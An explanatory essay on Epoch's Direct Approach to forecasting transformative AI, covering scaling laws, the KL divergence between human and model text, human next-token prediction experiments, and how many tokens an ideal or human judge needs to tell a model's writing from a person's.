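# Forecasting transformative AI from scaling laws and the reproduction of human text

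## The forecasting problem and the argument in outline

The Direct Approach is a method for forecasting when artificial intelligence will be able to transform the economy. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed it in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* at Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, get better at predicting human text as developers train them with more data and computing power, and a fairly simple formula describes how fast they improve. Barnett and Besiroglu use the formula to estimate how much computing it would take to train a model whose writing an expert could not tell from a human expert's over some chosen length, such as that of a scientific paper. They treat that amount as an upper limit on the computing needed, because a model that can write such papers can presumably do the science, and some other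 system may be able to do it with less. They then use a projection of future computing power to estimate the year when that amount will be available.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool built on the method, defines transformative AI as AI that, if widely deployed, would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. This definition descends from one that Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave in 2016. Because it is hard to check, Barnett gave a numerical version in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. Under that version, transformative AI arrives in the first year after 2022 in which either gross world product or world energy consumption exceeds its previous peak by 30 per cent, or fewer than one billion humans remain alive. The world economy now grows by 2 or 3 per cent a year. The energy test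 covers growth that economic statistics miss, and the population test covers catastrophe.

The Direct Approach estimates when a model will have the required ability. Firms and laboratories might not put that ability to use until well afterward, and Barnett expects the lag to exceed a year.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, the units into which software splits text. One token is about three quarters of an English word. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Researchers call such models autoregressive. During training, the model predicts each next token in text that people have already written. The training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that training sets) to raise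 slightly the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this for billions or trillions of tokens.

The loss measures how poorly the model predicts text. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 1/2, and 4.61 for a probability of 1/100. The average loss per token over a large body of text is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats.

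We can calculate that average for a toy language. Suppose only three words can follow "the cat": "sat", "ran" and "slept". Human writers pick "sat" half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. An early model swaps the first two probabilities, assigning 1/4 to "sat", 1/2 to "ran" and 1/4 to "slept". Its loss is 1.386 nats when the next word is "sat" or "slept", which happens three quarters of the time, and 0.693 nats when it is "ran". Its average loss is therefore 3/4 × 1.386 + 1/4 × 0.693 ≈ 1.213 nats.

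A perfect model, one that had the human frequencies exactly, would still pay 1.040 nats on average. That floor is the entropy of the human text. No amount of skill gets below it, because the writers themselves vary and someone who knows all their habits still cannot say which word comes next. What the early model pays above the floor, 0.173 nats, is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the human distribution and the model's. With p for the human distribution and q for the model's, the decomposition is

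H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where H(p, q) is the cross-entropy loss and H(p) the entropy. Written out, KL(p‖q) is the sum over all words x of p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x)).

| | "sat" | "ran" | "slept" | Loss | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.040 | 1.040 | 0 |
| Early model | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.213 | 1.040 | 0.173 |
| Later model | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.067 | 1.040 | 0.027 |

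The method depends on the fact that the same quantity also measures evidence. Suppose a reader knows both distributions exactly but does not know whether a human or the early model is writing. The word "sat" is twice as likely from the human, so it counts ln 2, or 0.693 nats, in favour of a human author. "Ran" is twice as likely from the model, so it counts 0.693 nats against. "Slept" is equally likely from both and counts for nothing. If a human is writing, the reader gains on average 0.5 × 0.693 − 0.25 × 0.693 = 0.173 nats per word, which is the KL divergence again. If the later model replaces the early one, the reader gains on average 0.027 nats per word and needs about six times as much text to become equally sure.

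### The scaling law

For real text nobody knows the entropy in advance, so a single measured loss does not reveal how much of it a better model could remove. Many losses from models of different sizes can give an estimate. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

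L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that remains however large N and D become, and Hoffmann and colleagues write that it should correspond to the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the penalty for learning from a limited sample in a limited number of steps. A, B, α and β are constants that set the size of the two penalties and how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

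Chinchilla, the model that the team built to test its findings, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 nats per token. The last two terms make up the reducible loss, about 0.25. Doubling the parameters would cut the 0.08 term by a fifth, and doubling the data would cut the 0.16 term by a little less than a fifth.

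Larger models and more training data both require more computing power. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is close to 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction, and calculating how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. Chinchilla's training compute was roughly 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between a larger model and more data, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in about equal proportion. If developers follow that rule, the loss depends on compute alone.

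The finding held up in one test. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The exact constants are less certain, because Epoch's researchers found inconsistencies in the published data when they tried to replicate the fit in 2024, as Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* recounts.

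Barnett and Besiroglu combine the formula with the decomposition. If E is the entropy, then the reducible loss is the KL divergence per token between human text and the model, and the formula can be used to forecast how hard it will be to tell future models from people. Strictly, though, E is only the loss that this family of models approaches on this kind of text as the models grow. If the models have some built-in limit, such as a cap on how much text they can take in at once, then the true entropy lies below E, and the reducible loss understates how easily a perfectly informed reader could spot them. Barnett conceded this when a commenter raised it in 2023, but replied that E should equal the entropy for a sufficiently broad class of models.

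### From a loss to an ability

The formula predicts a loss for any compute budget. Training a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters on ten times its data would take a hundred times the compute, and should lower the loss from 1.94 to about 1.81. Nobody can tell from that number whether the model could draft a contract or find the error in a proof. The Direct Approach tries to solve this problem.

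Neither of the two obvious thresholds works. The first is E, where the model's text would match human text perfectly, but under the formula, a model would reach E only with infinite parameters and infinite data. The second is the score people get when predicting the next word. Even people who write very well are bad at this, and language models surpassed people long before the models were good enough to be hired as researchers.

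Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* reports that scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are fairly predictable from scaling once models have made some progress on them. But scores can rise steeply after a long flat stretch, so weak models' results are of little help in forecasting far ahead. A benchmark forecast also leaves open how useful a high-scoring model would be in an office or a laboratory.

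### How the idea arose

In 2020 OpenAI published scores on a wide range of benchmarks for eight models of different sizes, the largest of them GPT-3. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) used these scores to try to predict how future models would perform. All eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which was far too much data for the small ones, so model size alone would have been a misleading guide. He therefore plotted accuracy against loss, extended the curves, and used an earlier scaling law to estimate how much compute each point on them would take. Most categories of task improved at similar rates, but accuracy on arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat at first and then rose sharply.

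Finnveden's best guess was that even a model that beat every benchmark he plotted would fall well short of people on much of the work that matters. Benchmark designers often throw out questions that existing models can answer, which makes it even harder to tell what a score means outside the test.

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote the most influential forecast of that period, a 2020 draft report known as Bio Anchors. It estimates the compute needed for transformative AI from six comparisons with biology, called anchors. The highest, based on the computation performed over the whole of evolution, is about 10^41 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra spread 90 per cent of her probability over the anchors and reserved 10 per cent for the chance that all of them are much too low. In the central version, as Finnveden summarises it, the report estimates how many parameters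 a network would need to match a person at a task, and then how many training samples a network of that size requires. The compute needed per sample depends on how long it takes to see whether a change to the network helped. For GPT-3 this takes a single token, but a task where a strategy can be judged only after several days might need 100,000 times as much compute per sample.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky judged Bio Anchors the best method then available for a best-guess estimate. Its central forecast fell in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, dismisses that date as no longer plausible, though it credits the report with foreseeing the present boom. Cotra had also considered extrapolating the performance of AI systems directly, but she set the idea aside because it was unclear which measure to use.

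In 2021, Barnett proposed perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, as a measure. He collected the best published results on eight text datasets, fitted a straight trend line to each, and looked for the date at which the line would reach an estimate of the entropy of English that goes back to Claude Shannon's work around 1950. One way of fitting the lines gave dates from November 2021 to November 2034, with a median of June 2022. He concluded that a human-level language model would probably arrive in the mid-2020s, with wide uncertainty. The weakness was his threshold for "human-level", a loss equal to the entropy. Hoffmann and colleagues later published a formula showing that a model approaches that loss without ever reaching it. Human-level performance therefore had to correspond to a loss slightly above the entropy, and Barnett's method could not determine how far above.

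Barnett and Besiroglu fill that gap with the length of text a judge needs to recognise a model's writing. They present the result as an alternative to Bio Anchors. They object that its distribution of compute requirements spans over 20 orders of magnitude, and that such models forecast only the final milestone, which leaves nothing to check along the way. The first objection is a little awkward for them, because they had to plot their own first distribution on an axis running from 10^5 to 10^65 FLOP. Their better point is that experiments could narrow their distribution, for instance by measuring how much text people need before they recognise a model's writing.

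When Barnett announced the method, he wrote that the most likely outcome was that it would prove useless for forecasting transformative AI. He published it anyway because he suspected that the existing models were worse.

### The argument

The forecast needs six premises.

1. **Reducible loss measures distinguishability.** Picture an ideal judge, who knows the human and the model distribution exactly and updates by Bayes' rule. The lower the reducible loss, the more text this judge must read to decide who wrote it, and the relation is close to inverse: halve the reducible loss and the judge needs about twice the text. Given that E really is the entropy of human text, this follows from the statistical theory of sequential tests, with some approximations.

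2. **Human judges are slower than the ideal judge by a constant factor.** People miss most of the faint statistical clues. If the ideal judge needs 100 tokens and the slowdown factor is 50, a human expert needs 5,000. Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurement of the factor and polled their colleagues at Epoch for guesses. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, doubted that a single factor was the right shape at all, since people sometimes take a clue as pointing the wrong way, and that is a different failing from slowness.

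3. **The scaling law holds far beyond its data.** Barnett's central guess in 2023 for the compute that transformative AI requires was around 10^32 FLOP, more than a hundred million times what Chinchilla used. In favour of the premise, researchers have found laws of the same form for images and other kinds of data, and over many orders of magnitude. Sempere nonetheless expected most of the uncertainty in the forecast to come from here.

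4. **Indistinguishable output implies competence.** If a model's papers were worse than a scientist's in some way that mattered, a good judge could use the defect to pick them out. So if no judge can pick them out, the model must be at least as competent as the people it imitates. Barnett and Besiroglu call this the fundamental assumption of their approach and trace the intuition to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation.

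5. **Producing the output amounts to doing the work.** Epoch AI takes scientific research as the task to watch, because cheap automated research would probably speed up economic growth a great deal, and takes the scientific paper as its product. But a paper reports things that happened outside the text, such as experiments. Barnett's defence was that if the papers are truly good, and neither fraudulent nor the product of massaged statistics, then whatever process made them must have carried out the steps of research reliably. He also granted that science takes a lot more than thinking well, and that the step from capable AI reasoners to a transformed economy was questionable.

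6. **Compute will grow as projected.** The interactive model projects spending on training and the price of hardware, which together give the number of operations that a developer can afford in each year. It multiplies this by the gain from better algorithms to get effective compute. The forecast year is the one in which effective compute passes the requirement that the other premises yield.

If all six hold, then by that year developers will be able to train a model that can do the work. That year is the latest date for transformative AI rather than the expected date, because a model whose output is indistinguishable from a person's is competent, but a model can be competent without producing such output. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of Go, where a program can be very strong while playing in a way that no one would mistake for a person's. A system might likewise do excellent research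 in a style that is recognizably not human. Convergence Analysis add that AI might transform society by some route other than science. Either possibility would make the actual date earlier, so the bound would still hold.

Sempere describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on compute, and wished that the report had made this more obvious. Epoch AI calls the bound soft. Less compute may be enough, and the bound is only as reliable as its premises. Slower growth in compute, or a scaling law that flattens out, would make the latest date later by some number of years. So would judges who are more discerning than Epoch's staff guessed, since a model would then need a lower loss to convince them. The fourth and fifth premises affect whether there is a bound at all. If a model can write a convincing paper without being able to do what the paper describes, the year in which it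 first does so puts no limit on when transformative AI arrives.

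## When a model's text cannot be told from a human's

The Direct Approach needs a loss between that of human predictors, which even weak models beat, and the entropy of text, which no model can reach. Experiments on how well people predict text show how wide that range is.

### How well people predict text

Researchers first measured human prediction to estimate the entropy of English. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon reduced the language to 27 symbols, the letters and the space, and had people guess an unfamiliar passage one symbol at a time. They guessed each symbol until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In one typical run of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times.

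The guess counts hold the same information as the passage, because an exact copy of the subject could rebuild the passage from them by making the same guesses in the same order. The passage's entropy per symbol therefore cannot exceed that of the counts, and Shannon calculated an upper bound from how often each count occurred. He also derived a lower bound, which strictly holds only for an ideal guesser. His main experiment used a hundred samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject could see the 14 preceding letters, the first guess was right 60 per cent of the time and the upper bound was 2.1 bits per letter (a bit is 0.693 nats). With 100 preceding letters, the first guess was right 80 per cent of the time and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits.

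The bounds are far apart because guess counts show only how a person ranks the letters, and many different sets of probabilities produce the same ranking, as the computer scientist Matt Mahoney points out. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, inferred the probabilities from bets. At each step the subject divided all her capital among the 27 symbols, and the stake on the correct one paid back 27-fold. Someone who always had half her money on the correct symbol would multiply her capital by 13.5 each time, which corresponds to an entropy of 1 bit. Debowski (2018) gives the result as 1.25 bits per character for a committee of gamblers, on the same biography that Shannon used. Mahoney considers the method tedious and warns of a bias in the probabilities people assign.

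These figures are the scores of human predictors, and the entropy itself may be much lower. A compression program is also a predictor, since it saves space by giving short codes to likely text. Teahan and Cleary (1996) compressed English to 1.46 bits per character, which is worse than the gamblers' score. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) reports that by early 2024 the best program had compressed a large extract from Wikipedia to about 0.86 bits per character. Liu also converts E, the floor in the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, to 0.54 bits per character, taking a token as 4.5 characters. The same conversion puts Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 nats per token at about 0.62 bits per character, half the committee's figure. The comparison is rough because the texts and alphabets differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an entropy estimate based on human guessing mostly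 reflects how well humans guess. Barnett's 2021 forecast took its threshold from such estimates, which probably helps explain why his trend lines reached it so early.

### People against language models

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had people and models predict the next token in passages from web pages. In their first experiment, 60 people made 18,530 guesses and saw the right answer after each one. They were right 29 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for GPT-3. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each and still scored between 26 and 32 per cent, so practice did not help quickly. Some of the gap may come from the tokens themselves, which can split words in places that make no sense to a person. When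 Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably, though this filter also removes many rare names that models can predict and people cannot.

Models are trained to assign a high probability to the real next token, not just to guess the most likely one, so a second experiment estimated people's loss. In it, 54 people saw a prompt and two candidates for the next token, one from the real text and one from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. They chose one of eleven levels of confidence, from 1 to 99 per cent, that a given candidate was the real one. In principle, comparing the real token with every alternative would reveal the probability a person gives it. For example, someone who thinks all the alternatives together are a third as likely as the real token gives the real token a probability of 3/4. Nobody could make that many comparisons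 with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the researchers sampled alternatives from GPT-2 small and weighted the answers to account for the rest.

The 1,640 answers implied a higher loss for people than for GPT-2 small. This estimate is less reliable than the first experiment's, because some participants found the scoring hard to understand, and Shlegeris and colleagues think part of the human loss reflects difficulty in stating calibrated probabilities rather than weakness at language. The results are still more convincing than the commonly cited earlier figure, which put people well ahead of GPT-3. That figure came from asking people how human various sentences looked, fitting a curve to the ratings of much weaker models, and extrapolating far beyond those models.

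People still wrote better than GPT-2. A writer needs only one good continuation, but a predictor has to assign a sensible probability to every plausible one, including those that depend on the author's habits or an obscure fact. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that models' greater general knowledge may confound the comparison. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, think this knowledge explains much of models' advantage at prediction. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3's developers trained it on as many as 15 trillion. A model is therefore much more likely than a typical reader to know that "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" continues with "Tupelo". Models can also recall exact words from many pages back.

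Oh and Linzen treated models as a tool for studying how people read. Early models that predicted text better also matched people's reading speeds better, but studies from about 2022 onward found the reverse. Models had become so good at prediction that the words they gave low probability were no longer the same ones people found surprising. A forecaster who waited for models to match human prediction would therefore have declared success with GPT-2 or an earlier model.

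### The entropy as a threshold

The loss predicted by the scaling law never reaches the entropy, because each hundredfold increase in compute only roughly halves the reducible loss. No one can independently confirm that E is the right value for the entropy, either. A better predictor can show that the entropy is lower than people had thought, but no general method can prove that it is not lower still. Liu illustrates this with a string of digits that appears random but comes from far along the decimal expansion of π. Anyone who recognises the string can predict every digit, so its entropy is zero.

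### k-performance

Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance on a task as the average number of samples a given judge needs to reliably tell the model's behaviour from a human expert's. For language, a sample is a token. The judge may have tools and unlimited time. A better judge needs fewer samples, so the same model has a lower k-performance.

Their example is chess, where a sample is one move and the judge is a grandmaster. If a model has a k-performance of 250, a grandmaster watching it needs 250 moves on average to tell its play from another grandmaster's. Nearly all games end sooner, so a single game will usually leave the judge unsure. The model's play should therefore be about as good as a grandmaster's, or better. Passing such a test may not always show ability, but the example suggests a natural length for the test, which is one complete piece of work. For a scientist,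 that might be a paper.

Forecasting with k-performance requires calculating it from the loss. This calculation is possible for an ideal judge, and the slowdown factor then adjusts the result for human judges.

### How much text the ideal judge needs

The calculation comes from Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked out in the 1940s how to choose between two hypotheses while evidence is still arriving. The ideal judge starts with even odds on whether the samples come from the human distribution p or the model's distribution q. We assume for now that the samples are independent, like coin flips.

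By Bayes' rule, each sample x multiplies the odds in favour of a human by the likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x). If the human is twice as likely as the model to produce x, the odds double. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so after n samples

ln(odds) = ln(p(x₁)/q(x₁)) + ln(p(x₂)/q(x₂)) + … + ln(p(xₙ)/q(xₙ))

When a human is writing, the average term in this sum is KL(p‖q), which is also the reader's average gain per word in the toy language of "sat", "ran" and "slept". When the model is writing, the average term is −KL(q‖p), in which p and q have swapped places. Individual samples often favor the wrong answer, so the log-odds go up and down, but over time they tend toward the right one. Mathematicians call this a random walk with drift.

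The judge keeps reading until the odds reach some chosen level in either direction. If that level is 10 to 1, the judge stops when the log-odds reach ln 10, about 2.303, or −2.303. No other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer samples on average.

A theorem known as Wald's identity then gives the average length of the test. If K is the number of samples at which the judge stops,

average ln(odds) at stopping = average K × KL(p‖q)

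This would be obvious if the judge had fixed K in advance: a hundred steps that average 0.02 add up to 2 on average. The theorem extends it to a judge who decides along the way, as long as the decision never depends on samples still to come. If the log-odds equal ln 10 at stopping, then

average K ≈ ln 10 / KL(p‖q)

For a language model the KL divergence per token is the reducible loss, which leads to the rule of thumb that Liu uses:

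k ≈ ln 10 / reducible loss

Asking for odds of 99 to 1 instead of 10 to 1 doubles k, near enough, because ln 99 is about twice ln 10.

As a worked example, let the human be a fair coin and the model a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Each tail multiplies the odds in favour of the fair coin by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, and each head multiplies them by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If the coin is in fact fair, the average step is

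0.5 × ln 1.25 + 0.5 × ln 0.83 ≈ 0.020 nats

and the rule gives 2.303/0.0204, or about 113 flips. That is a believable number. In 113 flips a fair coin lands heads about 56 times and the other coin about 68 times, a difference that is just large enough to stand out from ordinary luck.

The formula that Barnett and Besiroglu derive gives somewhat smaller numbers, because it allows for wrong verdicts. A judge who stops at odds of 10 to 1 is wrong once in 11 times, and on those occasions the walk ends at −ln 10 instead of ln 10. The average log-odds at stopping are therefore (10/11 − 1/11) × ln 10, or about 1.88, and the judge needs 18 per cent fewer samples than the rule predicts. (They give one formula for each possible author, and one of the two has a stray minus sign that would make the number of samples negative.)

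| Comparison | KL divergence per sample, in nats | Samples by the rule | Samples allowing for wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language, early model | 0.173 | 13 | 11 |
| Toy language, later model | 0.027 | 84 | 69 |
| Fair coin and 60/40 coin | 0.020 | 113 | 92 |
| Human text and Chinchilla | 0.25 | 9 | 8 |

By this calculation, an ideal judge would recognise Chinchilla after nine tokens, or about seven words. No person could do that, which is why the allowance for human judges matters so much to the forecast. In the chess example, a k-performance of 250 means that the grandmaster gains 2.303/250, or about 0.009 nats, per move. After 40 moves by the model, the typical odds would have moved from even to only about 1.4 to 1.

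### Evidence that comes in lumps

Both columns of the table assume that the judge stops at exactly 10 to 1, but in practice the last sample carries the odds past that. In the toy language with the early model, "sat" doubles the odds, "ran" halves them and "slept" leaves them unchanged, so they can be 8 to 1 or 16 to 1 but never 10 to 1. The judge therefore has to continue until the odds reach 16 to 1, which takes about 14 words on average when a human is writing. The rule's estimate of 13 words is closer to this than the more careful formula's 11, because the rule leaves out two effects that act in opposite directions.

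One coin flip changes the odds by at most a quarter, so the coins cause less trouble than language models could. Sempere objected that a model's output might be nearly indistinguishable from a person's most of the time but occasionally contain a clear giveaway, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated images or an unnatural move in chess. A judge who saw one would go from near ignorance to near certainty in a single step, landing far past the threshold.

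A made-up case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model writes exactly as a person does, except that one token in a thousand is a glaring error of a kind that people make once in a billion tokens. Each normal token counts about 0.001 nats in favour of a human author, while an error counts 13.8 nats against, which is odds of a million to one. The scaling law measures the loss on human text, where these errors almost never occur, so the reducible loss is only 0.001 and the rule predicts a k-performance of 2,300 tokens. But a judge reading the model's own output usually decides at the first error. About one time in ten, no error appears within 2,300 tokens, and the judge wrongly concludes that a person is writing. The judge stops after about 900 tokens on average, and whenever an error has appeared, the odds against a human author are at least 100,000 to 1.

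The rule goes wrong here because it uses the wrong KL divergence. Training measures KL(p‖q), an average over human text, but a judge reading the model's text gathers evidence at the rate KL(q‖p), an average over that text. Liu treats the two as equal once the model is close enough to the human. They are nearly equal for the coins, where they give 113 and 114 flips, but KL(q‖p) is about 13 times larger for the model with glaring errors. Substituting it into the rule gives 180 tokens, which is now far too few, because each error delivers its evidence all at once and the judge cannot stop partway through it.

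So the judge needs about 40 per cent of the predicted length to tell this model's text from a human's. That fraction stays the same if the errors are ten or a hundred times rarer, because the predicted and true lengths grow in proportion. Sempere did not expect the assumption to introduce much error, and this case supports him, because a factor of two or three is small in a forecast whose compute requirements span dozens of orders of magnitude.

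### From coin flips to language

Words, unlike coin flips, are not independent. "Presley" is likely after "Elvis", so it gives the reader little new information. The judge can account for this by comparing each token's probability under p and q given all the text before it. The log-likelihood ratios still add up, but the derivation also needs their average to be steady, which isn't guaranteed when the samples are dependent.

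Barnett and Besiroglu get a steady average by treating language as stationary and ergodic. A source of text is stationary if its statistics are the same throughout, so that a given phrase is as likely to begin at the ten-thousandth token as at the tenth. It is ergodic if a single long enough text is representative of everything the source might produce. Liu describes an ergodic speaker as someone with only one speech. If you record it twice for long enough, a long stretch of one recording will match the other once you shift it.

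For a source of this kind, a predictor's average loss per token approaches a fixed value as the text gets longer, by the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem. The values for the human distribution and the model differ by the reducible loss, so over a long text the judge gains evidence at that rate per token, as with coins, and the same rule applies.

Real writing is neither stationary nor ergodic. It isn't stationary because the abstract, methods section and references of a research paper each have their own statistics. It isn't ergodic because a writer who starts a research paper does not switch to a football report halfway through, and this can make the forecast wrong. For example, a source might produce equal numbers of football reports and research papers, with each document keeping to one subject. If a model's reducible loss is 0 on the football reports and 0.04 on the research papers, the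 average is 0.02, and the rule predicts that the judge will need 115 tokens. The judge actually needs about 58 for a research paper and can never decide about a football report. A forecaster who used the average would overestimate the model's k-performance on research papers by a factor of two.

Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the assumption is false, because the probability of a word can depend on words arbitrarily far back, but they consider it a useful approximation. Sempere also thought it reasonable, though he was less comfortable with it than with the assumption about stopping at the threshold. He wished they had discussed when it fails.

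Dependence over long distances is the most familiar difficulty. A model might write 20 good pages and then contradict a result from the second. Such a slip may affect only a few tokens and barely change the average loss, yet still be enough for a judge to identify the model. If slips like this become more common as a text gets longer, the judge gathers evidence faster in a paper than in a paragraph, and extrapolating from the average loss overstates how hard the model is to identify. Shannon expected English to become more predictable still when a reader could use the structure of whole paragraphs and chapters, but he also warned that over such lengths the measurements become erratic and depend more on the type of text. Today's models have an advantage over those of 2023 because, as Oh and Linzen describe, their context can cover tens of thousands or even millions of words, and their memory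 of it does not fade. That removes one cause of contradictions, but a model may still make a claim that conflicts with an earlier passage in its context.

Sempere worried about texts that contain new scientific discoveries. If the source includes every text that people will ever write, a model has seen only the part that already exists. The term "COVID-19" was absent from medical papers before 2020 and common in them soon afterwards. A model trained on data up to 2019 could therefore write papers that are indistinguishable from those of 2019 but easy to tell from those of 2021. A fair judge would compare the model with human experts whose knowledge also stopped in 2019. But those experts could go on to make discoveries, and a low loss on old papers is only indirect evidence that the model could too.

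Barnett faced a version of this objection in 2023. He answered that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long stretches, not to copy an exact distribution. He added that models such as GPT-3.5 already wrote new poems. This fairly describes his aim, but it weakens the mathematical argument, because the rule applies only to copying a distribution. To extend it to discovery, he has to assume that a model that copies well enough has learned the methods that produced the text.

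Another problem is that some text depends on events outside it. The score in a football report depends on a match, and the figures in a research paper depend on an experiment. Nobody can predict these from the preceding text alone, so they count toward the entropy, and a model that invents scores with the right frequencies has no reducible loss on them. Its reports of matches that never took place would be impossible to tell from real ones by the text alone, but anyone who looked up the results would find that they were false. The definition of k-performance lets the judge use tools, and a judge of scientific papers would presumably want to repeat an experiment or at least inspect the data. The rule, however, counts only the evidence in the text. For a judge who can check a paper against the world, the true k-performance may be much shorter than the loss implies, and any amount of further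 training on text alone might fail to lengthen it.

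## How much worse human judges are than ideal ones

An ideal judge would recognise Chinchilla's writing after about nine tokens. If human judges have a slowdown factor (s) of 50, they need 50 times as many, about 460 tokens (350 words). A larger factor lowers the compute requirement, because a model needs less training to fool a weaker judge.

### Two kinds of slow reader

Barnett and Besiroglu suggest two ways in which a person might fall short of the ideal. An underweighting reader notices every clue but makes too little of it. The ideal judge adds the whole log-likelihood ratio of each token x to the log-odds, while this reader adds only a fraction:

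ln(odds after x) = ln(odds before x) + (1/s) × ln(p(x)/q(x))

An inattentive reader weighs clues correctly but misses most of them. The reader notices each token with probability 1/s and learns nothing from the others. People do something similar when they check a picture for malformed details and ignore the individual pixels, any of which could in theory be strong evidence.

On average the two readers are equally slow. The underweighting reader gains 1/s of the evidence in every token, and the inattentive reader gains all of the evidence in 1/s of the tokens. Either way, the average gain per token is the KL divergence divided by s, and the rule of thumb becomes

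k ≈ s × ln 10 / reducible loss

A reader with a slowdown factor of 2 needs about 226 flips instead of 113 to tell the fair coin from the 60/40 coin. This is true both of a reader who gives every flip half its proper weight and of one who ignores half the flips at random.

Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat the two models as interchangeable, but the models differ in how often the reader is right. The inattentive reader stops at odds of 10 to 1 and is right about 10 times in 11. A reader who underweights evidence by a factor of 2 stops when the odds feel like 10 to 1 but are really 100 to 1. With a factor of 50, the real odds would be 10^50 to 1, so the reader would claim to be about 90 per cent sure but almost never be wrong.

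Sempere objected that judges would not stay that slow for long, because they could notice their slowness, estimate it and update faster. A reader who gives clues too little weight can correct for this by guessing sooner when their cautious guesses keep turning out right, but a reader who misses the clues through inattention cannot. A lasting slowdown would therefore have to come mostly from inattention, and practice can reduce even that by teaching readers where to look.

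Epoch AI's interactive model represents its staff's guesses about the factor as a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. The 85th percentile is about 30 times the 15th, a difference that changes the compute requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls the factor perhaps the model's most subjective parameter.

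### Measuring the factor

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to replace the guesses. After plenty of practice, volunteers would read a text written by either people or a model, pressing a key to reveal each new word, and stop when they were 90 per cent sure which had written it. They would earn rewards for stopping early and for being right about 90 per cent of the time. The slowdown factor would be the average length they needed divided by the length the ideal judge needed. Repeating the test with other models would show whether the factor is constant, as Barnett and Besiroglu predict. Rewarding calibration would teach readers who underweight the evidence to stop sooner, so the result would mostly measure inattention.

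Liu doubted that anyone could work out the ideal judge's side of the comparison. A person could write the words "technically fork", but they may never occur in a given collection of human text, which leaves it unclear what probability the human distribution should give them. This makes it hard to calculate the likelihood ratio for a particular text, but the experiment needs only the average, which is the reducible loss. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) derives the same quantity differently, by showing that the best possible detector's chance of error shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer, at a rate equal to the cross-entropy minus the entropy. Uncertainty about E, the scaling law's estimate of the entropy, would still make the measured factor uncertain.

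A classifier could also estimate the likelihood ratio directly. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) trained language models to label each token as human or machine-written. If half the tokens come from each source, an ideal classifier's odds for a token equal its likelihood ratio, so we don't need to know the token's probability under either source. A real classifier would do worse than the ideal one, so comparing people with it would give a lower bound on the slowdown factor.

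Liu preferred to leave out human-written text and have readers tell apart two language models, or one model at two temperatures (settings that control how strongly it favours likely tokens). The experimenter could then calculate every likelihood ratio exactly. Readers would pay a small fee for each further character and then bet on the source, with the fee set so that they stop at odds of about 10 to 1. The drawback is that people may be better or worse at telling two models apart than at telling a model from a person.

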